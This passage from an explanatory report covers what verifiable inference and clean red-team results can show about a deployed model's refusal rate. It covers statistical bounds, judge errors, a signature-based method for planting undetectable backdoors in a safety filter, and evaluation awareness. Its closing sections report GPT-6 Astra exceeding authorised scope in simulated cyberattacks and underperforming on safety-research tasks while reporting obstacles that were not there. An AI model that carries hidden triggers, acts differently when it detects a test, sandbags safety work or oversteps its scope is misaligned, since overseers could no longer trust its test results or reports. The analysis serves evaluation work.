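| Same model, largest rounding difference | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

Except for the rounding row, the figures are the smallest differences Pal and colleagues found, so a threshold of 15 to 20 separates the honest runs from all the substitutions, including a single step of fine-tuning.

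In one protocol, the user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted request and compares the returned logits with a stored copy. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, but the comparison covers only those three. A provider that leaves out one random token from a request of 100 passes 97% of the time, although it saves almost no computation by doing so. An encrypted request also requires much more computation than an ordinary one.

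### A proof with every reply

A provider can keep its weights secret and still let customers check every reply if it attaches a proof to each one. FlashProve needs too much computation for this. FlashProve-Next, which Song published as an independent preprint in November 2026, reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the steps. To check a reply, the customer needs only the commitment, the request, the reply and the proof.

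The scheme allows for rounding in each result, and it also lets a limited share of the computation exceed that allowance. By default the limit is half, weighted by compute, as it is for tokens. Song warns that a provider could therefore skip just under half of the committed computation in every reply and still have it accepted.

Song defends the 50% limit by arguing that the common ways of saving money affect much more than half of the computation. Even rounding all the large weight matrices made at least 68% of the computation wrong in Song's measurements. A provider that mixed two models within each reply would have to keep both in memory and could save at most half the cost. A customer who doesn't accept this argument can ask for a stricter limit, but lowering it from 50% to 20% requires 981 checks instead of 315 and about 3.1 times the work.

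The allowance for rounding also lets a provider cheat by ignoring earlier text that has very little weight in the attention step, because the effect is no larger than a rounding error. Song estimates that, at best, this could save 12% to 15% of the computation on texts of 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Like ordinary rounding, it could change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

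Song's proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the hospital can't yet expect a proof with every answer. It could instead ask for proofs of 299 randomly chosen replies, which would give it a 95% chance of catching a provider that sends 1% of its questions to a cheaper model. The limits on computation and on tokens are set separately, and a hospital that relies on refusals should make the token limit much stricter.

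## Calculating what a passing result supports

Suppose the hospital has proof that the committed model refused all 2,000 requests, and good evidence that the same model now answers its patients. Suppose also that the provider didn't pick this run from several, and that the model responds to test requests as it would to real ones. The hospital still has to estimate how often the model will comply with harmful requests that nobody tested.

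### The bound from a clean run

Let *p* be the true failure rate, meaning the share of such requests with which the model would comply. If the auditor draws *n* requests independently from those the hospital will receive, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for random challenges. To get a bound, she looks for the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

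For 2,000 requests, this gives 0.15%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so she can rule it out with 95% confidence. The result is compatible with anything from zero to 1,500 failures per million similar requests. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the lower bound is zero whenever a test finds no failures.

"Similar requests" here means harmful ones. If the hospital's patients send a million messages a year and 1,000 of them are harmful, the bound allows an average of 1.5 harmful answers a year.

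A clean run is strong evidence against common failures and weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other, and calculating how much more likely a clean run is at the lower one. For 2,000 independent requests:

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run | How much likelier a clean run is at half that rate |
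|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2 in a billion | 24,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.5% | 2.7 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 1.001 times |

In the last row, the auditor would have seen almost the same thing whichever rate was true, so the test barely helps her choose between them. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical ceiling. For failure rates below about 14 in a million, even a clean run of that size leaves the figure in the last column below two. Kaur recommends that evaluators of such rare harms state this limit and rely on other evidence instead of asking for a bigger benchmark.

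### One failure in a million

To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 failure-free tests, or about three million. At FlashProve's speed and 1,024 tokens per request, proving them would take 323 days on one H100 and produce 56 TB of proofs. A provider with 100 of these chips could finish in a few days, so computation isn't the main obstacle.

The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

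Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that get inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test lasts about 16 months. A language model is closer to this case, since a provider can run thousands of requests in parallel. But Butler and Finelli add that the tester must also check whether each output is correct. A clinician who spent 30 seconds on each answer would need 25,000 hours to check three million answers.

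Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, then watches it run for some period without failing, should expect a 50:50 chance of failure within another period of the same length. After the model has refused all 2,000 harmful requests in the test, the hospital should therefore expect even odds of a failure in the next 2,000. Someone with good reasons to trust the model beforehand could expect better odds, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test.

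A provider's good record is one possible reason, though a fairly weak one. For a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again starting from ignorance. If a provider's last eight models all turned out safe enough, the probability for the ninth is 90%. Even that figure depends on the ninth model resembling the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

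In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Such tests still leave doubt about the test equipment and about whatever decides that an output is correct. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. How much anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

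A provider might try to reach a failure rate of one in a million by combining two safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates is correct only if they fail independently. If the model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and a separate safety filter independently misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million. If the filter instead misses half of the harmful answers the model actually gives, perhaps because the same disguise works on both, the combined rate is one in 2,000.

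Butler and Finelli warn against multiplying failure probabilities this way. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, tests can't show whether failures are independent, because joint failures are too rare to observe. The auditor should test the model and the filter together and calculate the bound from that result.

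### Requests that resemble one another

An auditor who needs 2,000 requests will usually write variations on a smaller number of scenarios. Suppose the auditor invented 200 scenarios and worded each in ten ways. If the model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine new scenarios would.

A standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of requests by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 10 wordings per scenario and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,000 requests then carry about as much information as 364 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.82%.

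Kaur cautions that this is a rough approximation, because 364 isn't an actual count, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each scenario its own failure rate. With the same correlation, the bound is 0.51%. The auditor should name the method she used, since the choice changes the result by more than a third.

Either way she needs a value for *ρ*, and she can't estimate it from a clean run, because without any failures she can't see whether failures cluster. She could estimate it from an earlier model that failed some of the requests, but the new model's failures may cluster differently.

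She can avoid the problem by counting scenarios instead of requests. The model passed 200 scenarios out of 200, so with 95% confidence at most 1.5% of scenarios would produce at least one failure across ten wordings. This bound holds however correlated the wordings are, as long as she drew the scenarios independently. For the next suite, she would learn more from 2,000 scenarios with one wording each.

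### Asking again and rewording

The hospital's manifest specifies one attempt per request at temperature 0. Many services run at higher temperatures, where a single attempt can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt 20 times with different random seeds and temperatures. A single run agreed with the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts. Three runs raised agreement to 95%.

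If a request produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, a majority verdict will almost always record it as safe, yet a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The auditor should use her 2,000 attempts on 2,000 different requests if she wants to estimate the average failure rate, but she needs to try each request many times if she wants to find out whether persistent users can get a harmful answer.

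Her record should show which of these she counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts that had produced a harmful answer. A reader can calculate a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of bad prompts. The reader can't calculate the share of bad answers, which is what users experience, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

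Small changes in wording have a similar effect, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families. Each has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

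The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and the variations in a family, the average fell to 86%. Given several tries, each model succeeded at least once in every family, so all five could do the tasks. Chance alone can cause much of such a drop. A model that errs at random on 3% of its tries has an 89% chance of getting four in a row right.

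These figures don't predict refusal rates, because almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong and that made the failure look absurd. But the same distinction matters to the hospital, because even when the failure rate per request is low, a worried or determined patient who words a question four ways can have a much higher chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

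### Requests outside the suite

The bound of 0.15% applies only to requests like those in the suite. Suppose 95% of the harmful requests the hospital will receive are like this, and nobody knows how the model responds to the other 5%. In the worst case, it complies with all of them, and the overall bound is 0.95 × 0.15% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.1%.

Nearly all of the 5.1% bound comes from the 5% that the suite doesn't cover. If the auditor wrote ten times as many requests of the same kinds, the bound would fall only to 5.0%. If she instead extended the suite to cover half of the missing 5%, and kept the same bound for the covered part, the overall bound would fall to 2.6%. The hospital can also shrink the gap by limiting what the product does, for example by switching off web search if nobody tested the model with it.

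The true failure rate in the missing part may be far below 100%, but the test provides no evidence of that. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the tested requests to the real ones. To measure how much the two can differ, Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real messages. Part of this gap is expected because most real messages are harmless, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a fairer comparison.

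The 95% figure needs separate evidence. The auditor could take 1,000 harmful requests from the hospital's logs and check how many fall within the suite's categories. If 50 don't, the true share outside them could still be a little over 6%. The logs also wouldn't include any new kind of request that patients start sending next year.

### Coverage tables

To decide what falls within the suite, the auditor needs categories. For a hospital, they might include these:

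| Dimension | Examples | A failure that a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Overdoses, self-harm, poisons, weapons | The model refuses questions about weapons but gives lethal doses |
| Language | English, Polish, Arabic, a mixture | It refuses in English and complies in Polish |
| Conversation length | One message, five, twenty | It refuses at first and gives way in the fifteenth message |
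| Tools | None, web search, patient records | It repeats instructions from a web page |
| User type | Patient, nurse, child, attacker | It accepts an attacker's claim to be a nurse |

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes similar choices in a company's tests of a real product, an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The tests cover 34 families of scenario, English and Mandarin in equal shares, anonymous and verified customers, and conversations with five to nine customer messages. The length matters because some mistakes can't be seen in a single message. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the basket, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To respond safely, the agent has to compare the allergy with items the customer chose earlier. A hospital's model has to make the same kind of comparison when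 a patient mentions kidney disease early on and asks about a painkiller ten messages later.

Covering every combination of conditions takes many requests. Eight hazards, six languages, three conversation lengths, three sets of tools and four types of user make 1,728 combinations, so a suite of 2,000 requests has barely more than one for each. To bring the bound in every combination down to 1%, the auditor would need 299 requests for each, or more than half a million in total. She could instead cover only the 48 pairs of hazard and language, with about 42 requests and a bound of 6.9% for each pair.

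The bound for a single hazard is also looser than the overall bound. If the 2,000 requests are spread evenly over the eight hazards, each hazard has 250 requests and a bound of 1.2%. For 95% confidence that all eight bounds hold at once, each has to rise to 2.0%, because any one of them could be wrong.

The overall claim also weakens when a user's mix of requests differs from the suite's. Suppose 60% of the hospital's harmful requests concern overdoses, but only an eighth of the suite does. In the worst case consistent with a clean run, all the failures are among the overdose requests, so the overall bound is 0.6 × 1.2%, or about 0.7%, not 0.15%. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability varies considerably between users. The auditor should therefore publish the number of requests in each category, so that a hospital and a bank can each calculate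 a bound for their own mix.

A coverage table can justify the statement that the model passed a certain number of tests in each category, and it shows which categories had no tests. Totals can mislead, because a table might list 300 requests in Polish and 250 about overdoses although none of the Polish requests concerns an overdose. Good results in neighbouring cells don't support a claim about an empty cell without some reason to think that the model treats the two kinds of request alike. The table also can't reveal a category that its designers never thought of.

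### Forecasting rare failures

So far the calculation has treated every refusal the same. But a refusal is more worrying if the model had a 10% chance of complying than if it had a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest compliance probabilities in a test to forecast failures that the test was too small to find.

The researchers estimated the probability that each request produces the unwanted answer. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is much faster than generating thousands of answers and counting the unwanted ones. They then examined how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

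Suppose the riskiest request in a typical 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

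They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the values. In a smaller experiment, they generated answers and searched them for a key word. Their predictions of whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

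The forecast depends on the trend in the ten highest values continuing beyond them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and maxima, gives reasons to expect such a trend under fairly general conditions. But a different kind of request, too rare to appear among the first 1,000, could break the trend. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so they didn't examine what happens when users change their behaviour.

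This would give the hospital useful information beyond "2,000 out of 2,000". The provider could also record the probability of a harmful answer to each request. If the ten highest values were all tiny and rose slowly, a pass would be more reassuring than if one of them were 5%. The estimate would still be a forecast, without the guaranteed error rate that the bound has.

### Mistakes by the judge

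A clean result can also mean that the judge missed the failures. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. They link the true failure rate to the rate the judge reports, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

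A zero-failure claim depends on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags 80% of harmful answers, the auditor has to divide her bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.15% to 0.19%. If it flags only 20%, the bound is 0.75%, the same as if she had tested 400 requests instead of 2,000. If it flags none of them, the result doesn't support any bound.

Zhang and colleagues found a case close to that extreme. The automated pass-or-fail check on their ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model's notes recorded a suspected fault in 125, but the check never used those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

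Published figures for judges often measure agreement with people instead of sensitivity. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the items sampled, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. That figure doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer safe misses all the harmful ones but still agrees with people 99% of the time.

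A known error rate allows a correction when the judge has flagged something. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 30 of 2,000 answers, or 1.5%, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The corrected rate is 0.005/0.89, or 0.56%, because most of the flags were probably false alarms. With no flags, the same formula gives −1.1%, which is impossible. The correction can't estimate how many failures the judge missed when it flagged none, so the auditor has to use the bound instead.

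To measure sensitivity, she needs harmful answers that people have labelled. A model that refused everything doesn't provide any, so she could take them from a weaker model. If the judge catches 45 of 50, its sensitivity is 90% in that sample, but the true figure could be as low as 80%. Sensitivity might also differ for the tested model, whose harmful answers could be subtler. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration for several models can bias a comparison between them if the judge's accuracy varies among them.

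With only 2,000 answers, people can read them all. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 17 hours. The judge's errors then no longer matter, although the readers may also make errors.

If nobody does this, the errors combine. For the 200 scenarios with ten wordings each, a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same scenario raises the bound to 0.82%. A judge that catches 80% of failures raises it to 1.03%, and leaving 5% of the hospital's harmful requests untested raises it to about 6.0%, 40 times the original figure. Having people read every answer would lower the bound to 5.8%, whereas covering half of the missing requests as well as the rest would lower it to 3.5%.

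## Why behaviour can differ outside the tested set

The bounds calculated so far assume that the model treats a test request like a real one, and a proof of the run can't confirm this. Suppose the provider has two models. Model A refuses every harmful request, and Model B refuses every harmful request except those in Polish. If all 2,000 requests in the suite are in English, both models get a perfect score, and their transcripts could be identical.

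Each model can have a valid proof, and an enclave would sign either result. The two records contain different commitments because the weights differ, but neither commitment reveals how its model handles Polish. A hospital can't tell which model it has from one of these records.

### The indistinguishability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this argument into a theorem. It uses three terms:

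- An evaluation regime is a finite test procedure together with all the conversations it can produce.
- An evaluation-awareness signal is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being in a test, such as a phrase in the system prompt or a uniform layout of requests. The signal can be weak, and the model need not explicitly recognise the test.
- The indistinguishability set contains every possible model that would produce the same results under the regime as the tested one. After an all-English test, it includes both Model A and Model B.

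The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The auditor observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour can depend on the signal.
3. At least two of the possible models behave alike in every tested conversation and differently in some other.

It concludes that no test under that regime can determine which of those two models the auditor has. The proof is that the probability of a transcript depends on how likely the auditor is to send each message and how likely the model is to give each reply. Both are the same for the two models, so every transcript is equally likely from either, and no scoring rule can tell them apart.

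Santos-Grueiro doesn't intend this as a universal impossibility result. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, that the models agree in every tested conversation. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, because Model B responds to language and not to signs of testing. But if a model can recognise tests, more tests of the same kind won't distinguish it from a safe model, because they carry the same signs.

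The paper simulates two such systems as agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed nine times and the other agent eight times. In use, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4% respectively.

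Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to give one label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On new requests, the model gave the intended label every time. When the system prompts were reworded, it did so in only 15.9% of cases, mostly because it stopped producing either label. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make a model behave differently under evaluation, though in this case the difference depended on particular wording. Santos-Grueiro trained this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop it on their own.

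### When the statistical bounds still hold

The theorem is about identifying a model, but the hospital wants to know how often its model will give harmful answers. Suppose the auditor secretly draws her 2,000 requests from the harmful ones that patients actually send, and nothing marks them as tests. If 5% of harmful requests are in Polish, about 100 of hers will be too, and the chance that none are is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴, so Model B would fail at once.

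Another model might comply with so few requests that the sample misses them all. The auditor couldn't distinguish that model from Model A, but the 0.15% bound would still limit how often patients got a harmful answer. The bound applies regardless of the model's inner workings, because the chance of a clean run depends only on the failure rate.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Being in a test can affect a model's reply only through the model's input. The probability of any kind of reply, such as a refusal, can therefore differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much the input reveals about whether the model is being tested. If the input reveals nothing, *I* is zero and the model behaves the same way in both settings.

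Suppose every request carries a weak hint about whether it is a test or real use, and the hint is right 55% of the time. *I* is then about 0.005, and the formula allows a gap of 10 percentage points. That is much too pessimistic for a clean run. A model that failed only when the hint pointed to real use would still get that hint in 45% of its tests. Its failure rate in use could be at most about 1.2 times (0.55/0.45) its failure rate in tests, so the hospital's bound would rise only from 0.15% to 0.18%.

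A clue that never appears in tests can do far more damage, because the requests that contain it are in effect untested. If a model reads the date in its system prompt and becomes less cautious on 1 January, tests run in December would not detect the change.

The theorem therefore matters in practice when the model can recognise the tests or when they don't represent real use. Behaviour can then differ for three reasons, which a secret sample of real requests would expose to different degrees:

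| Cause | Example | Would a secret sample of real requests expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to generalise | The model learned to refuse in English, and this doesn't extend to Polish | Yes, if the failures are common enough |
| Planted behaviour | Someone trained the model to comply when a request contains a code | No, if ordinary patients never use the code |
| Response to signs of testing | The model is more cautious when a request looks like a safety test | Yes, if nothing marks the sample as a test |

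### Failure to generalise

A model can behave differently on new requests because its training didn't cover them well, or because the instructions changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would go beyond the authorised scope of simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour was substantially less common when researchers added to the instructions that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. An attestation based only on tests with that explicit wording would have made Astra look much safer than it would be for customers who write vaguer instructions.

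Santos-Grueiro calls dependence on such a cue "fragility" and distinguishes it from strategic dependence, in which a model uses the cue to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two look the same within the test but need different remedies. More varied training might correct fragility, but it could teach a strategic model to recognise more kinds of test.

### Planted behaviour

A provider that knows the tests can prepare a model to pass them, as Luck and colleagues showed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest provider can hide bad behaviour even from tests it has never seen. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. The proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The hospital's provider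 might use one as a safety filter that labels requests harmful or harmless.

One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. In the safety filter, it would work like this:

1. The provider creates a private signing key and a matching public key, and builds a signature checker with the public key into the filter.
2. The filter treats part of every request as a message and another part as a possible signature on it.
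3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary request, the filter works normally.
4. If the signature is valid, the filter returns whatever verdict the provider wants.

Someone with the private key could sign a request for a poison recipe and get it past the altered filter. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one request on which the altered filter and the original differ. This holds even for an auditor who has the weights, although she might notice that the filter contains a signature checker. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which digital signatures also require.

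A second construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who has both the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The provider follows the method except that it draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the network's classification of any input by changing the input slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling these weights from honestly drawn ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography.

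A proof of correct training would not expose this backdoor, because the provider did train the model correctly. The proof would also have to show that the random numbers were generated honestly. The auditor could supply them, or several parties could generate them jointly, as in the draw of test requests described earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this helps only when the provider follows a training procedure that the customer specified. A hospital normally buys the provider's expertise along with its computing power, so it has no procedure of its own to check against.

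Training the model a little further may not disrupt a backdoor, because a provider can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer could instead add random noise to each input several times and average the outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but a provider who knows the noise level can design a bigger trigger.

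The hospital's 0.15% bound holds with either kind of backdoor, because ordinary patients don't have the key. But it doesn't limit what a key holder can do. That may be acceptable to a hospital worried about patients' own questions, but not to a government worried that a supplier could control the model.

Later work has extended these results and found ways around them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide backdoors from auditors who have the weights. The method works with any training procedure that ends by obfuscating the model, which means scrambling it so that nobody can learn how it works. The proof relies on a stronger cryptographic assumption, indistinguishability obfuscation. The paper also sketches a similar method for language models. An auditor can avoid this particular attack by refusing to certify obfuscated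 models.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The methods build on the fact that the answer for one input can sometimes be calculated from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct function is linear, such as multiplying by 3. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 50, asks the model about 57 and 50, and subtracts the answers to get 171 − 150 = 21. The model never receives 7, so a backdoor triggered by 7 is not activated. The defence works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, and nobody has found such a structure for deciding which medical requests a model should refuse.

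Attackers can also plant behaviour by adding doctored examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought auditors could probably detect these backdoors, since statistical methods for finding them already existed. An October 2026 paper makes the same distinction between poisoned data and provably hidden constructions in its title, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The theorems show what a skilled and dishonest provider could do in certain kinds of model, but they aren't evidence that existing language models contain such backdoors.

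### Noticing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In one test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

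The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 raised the question of whether it was in a test, not how often it decided that it was or changed its behaviour. If it raised the question just as often with real customers, doing so wouldn't distinguish tests from real use. Other AISI research this year is more worrying for anyone relying on an attestation, because every model tested could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from deployment data when asked to.

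A model's internal activity may also indicate whether it is being tested, even when its answers don't. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers reworded prompts until a model did worse than chance at saying whether it was in a test. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could still separate test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly. An auditor therefore can't show that her evaluation suite looks realistic just by asking the model.

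### Acting differently because of it

For the hospital, recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the desired property, which is that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. In a behavioural audit by Anthropic, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic's system card doesn't report how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

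A model that recognises most tests could get a perfect score even if it sometimes complies with harmful requests in use. Suppose a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests it doesn't recognise as tests and refuses all the ones it does. If it recognises 95% of the suite's 2,000 requests, only the other 100 test its normal behaviour, and it has a 37% chance of refusing them all. If it couldn't recognise tests, its chance of refusing all 2,000 would be about 2 in a billion. If it never mistook a patient's message for a test, it would comply with about ten of the hospital's 1,000 harmful messages a year.

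Researchers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by steering the model, which means changing its internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction that separates tests from deployment changed its behaviour on three unrelated tasks, while steering it in random directions had no such effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the size and direction of such effects varied between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions.

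Steering can mislead, however, because the direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with the one that makes the model refuse. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the two:

1. They collected reasoning texts in which an open model, QwQ-32B, wrote that it might be in a test.
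2. They compared the activity of each neuron during those sentences with its activity during the rest of the same texts, and picked the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences.
3. They held these neurons at their average level from the other sentences while the model answered harmful requests.

Holding selected neurons steady reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test in QwQ-32B and three versions of another open model, OLMo 3. The share had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, and it fell to at most 1.4%. Holding random neurons steady had little effect. QwQ-32B also refused less often, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway. Mentions of a test accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

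Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiment but kept the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model directly towards refusal. About half of the lost refusals came back, but the remarks about tests did not. Someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the whole drop on evaluation awareness. The remaining half could still be due to awareness that the model doesn't put into words, which is hard to measure.

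A model might also behave better in tests without a hidden aim. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering an open OpenAI model towards sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear, raised the model's evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. The model may be giving researchers the result they seem to expect. The hospital's test result would then be just as unreliable as if the model were scheming.

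### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra behaved very differently depending on the apparent purpose of the work. The company had known of the problem since August 20, when researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

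IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes how OpenAI measured this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. The tasks in each pair differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI scored the work against a hidden list of requirements. Astra completed about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two.

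OpenAI then left out successive groups of runs to see where the gap came from:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

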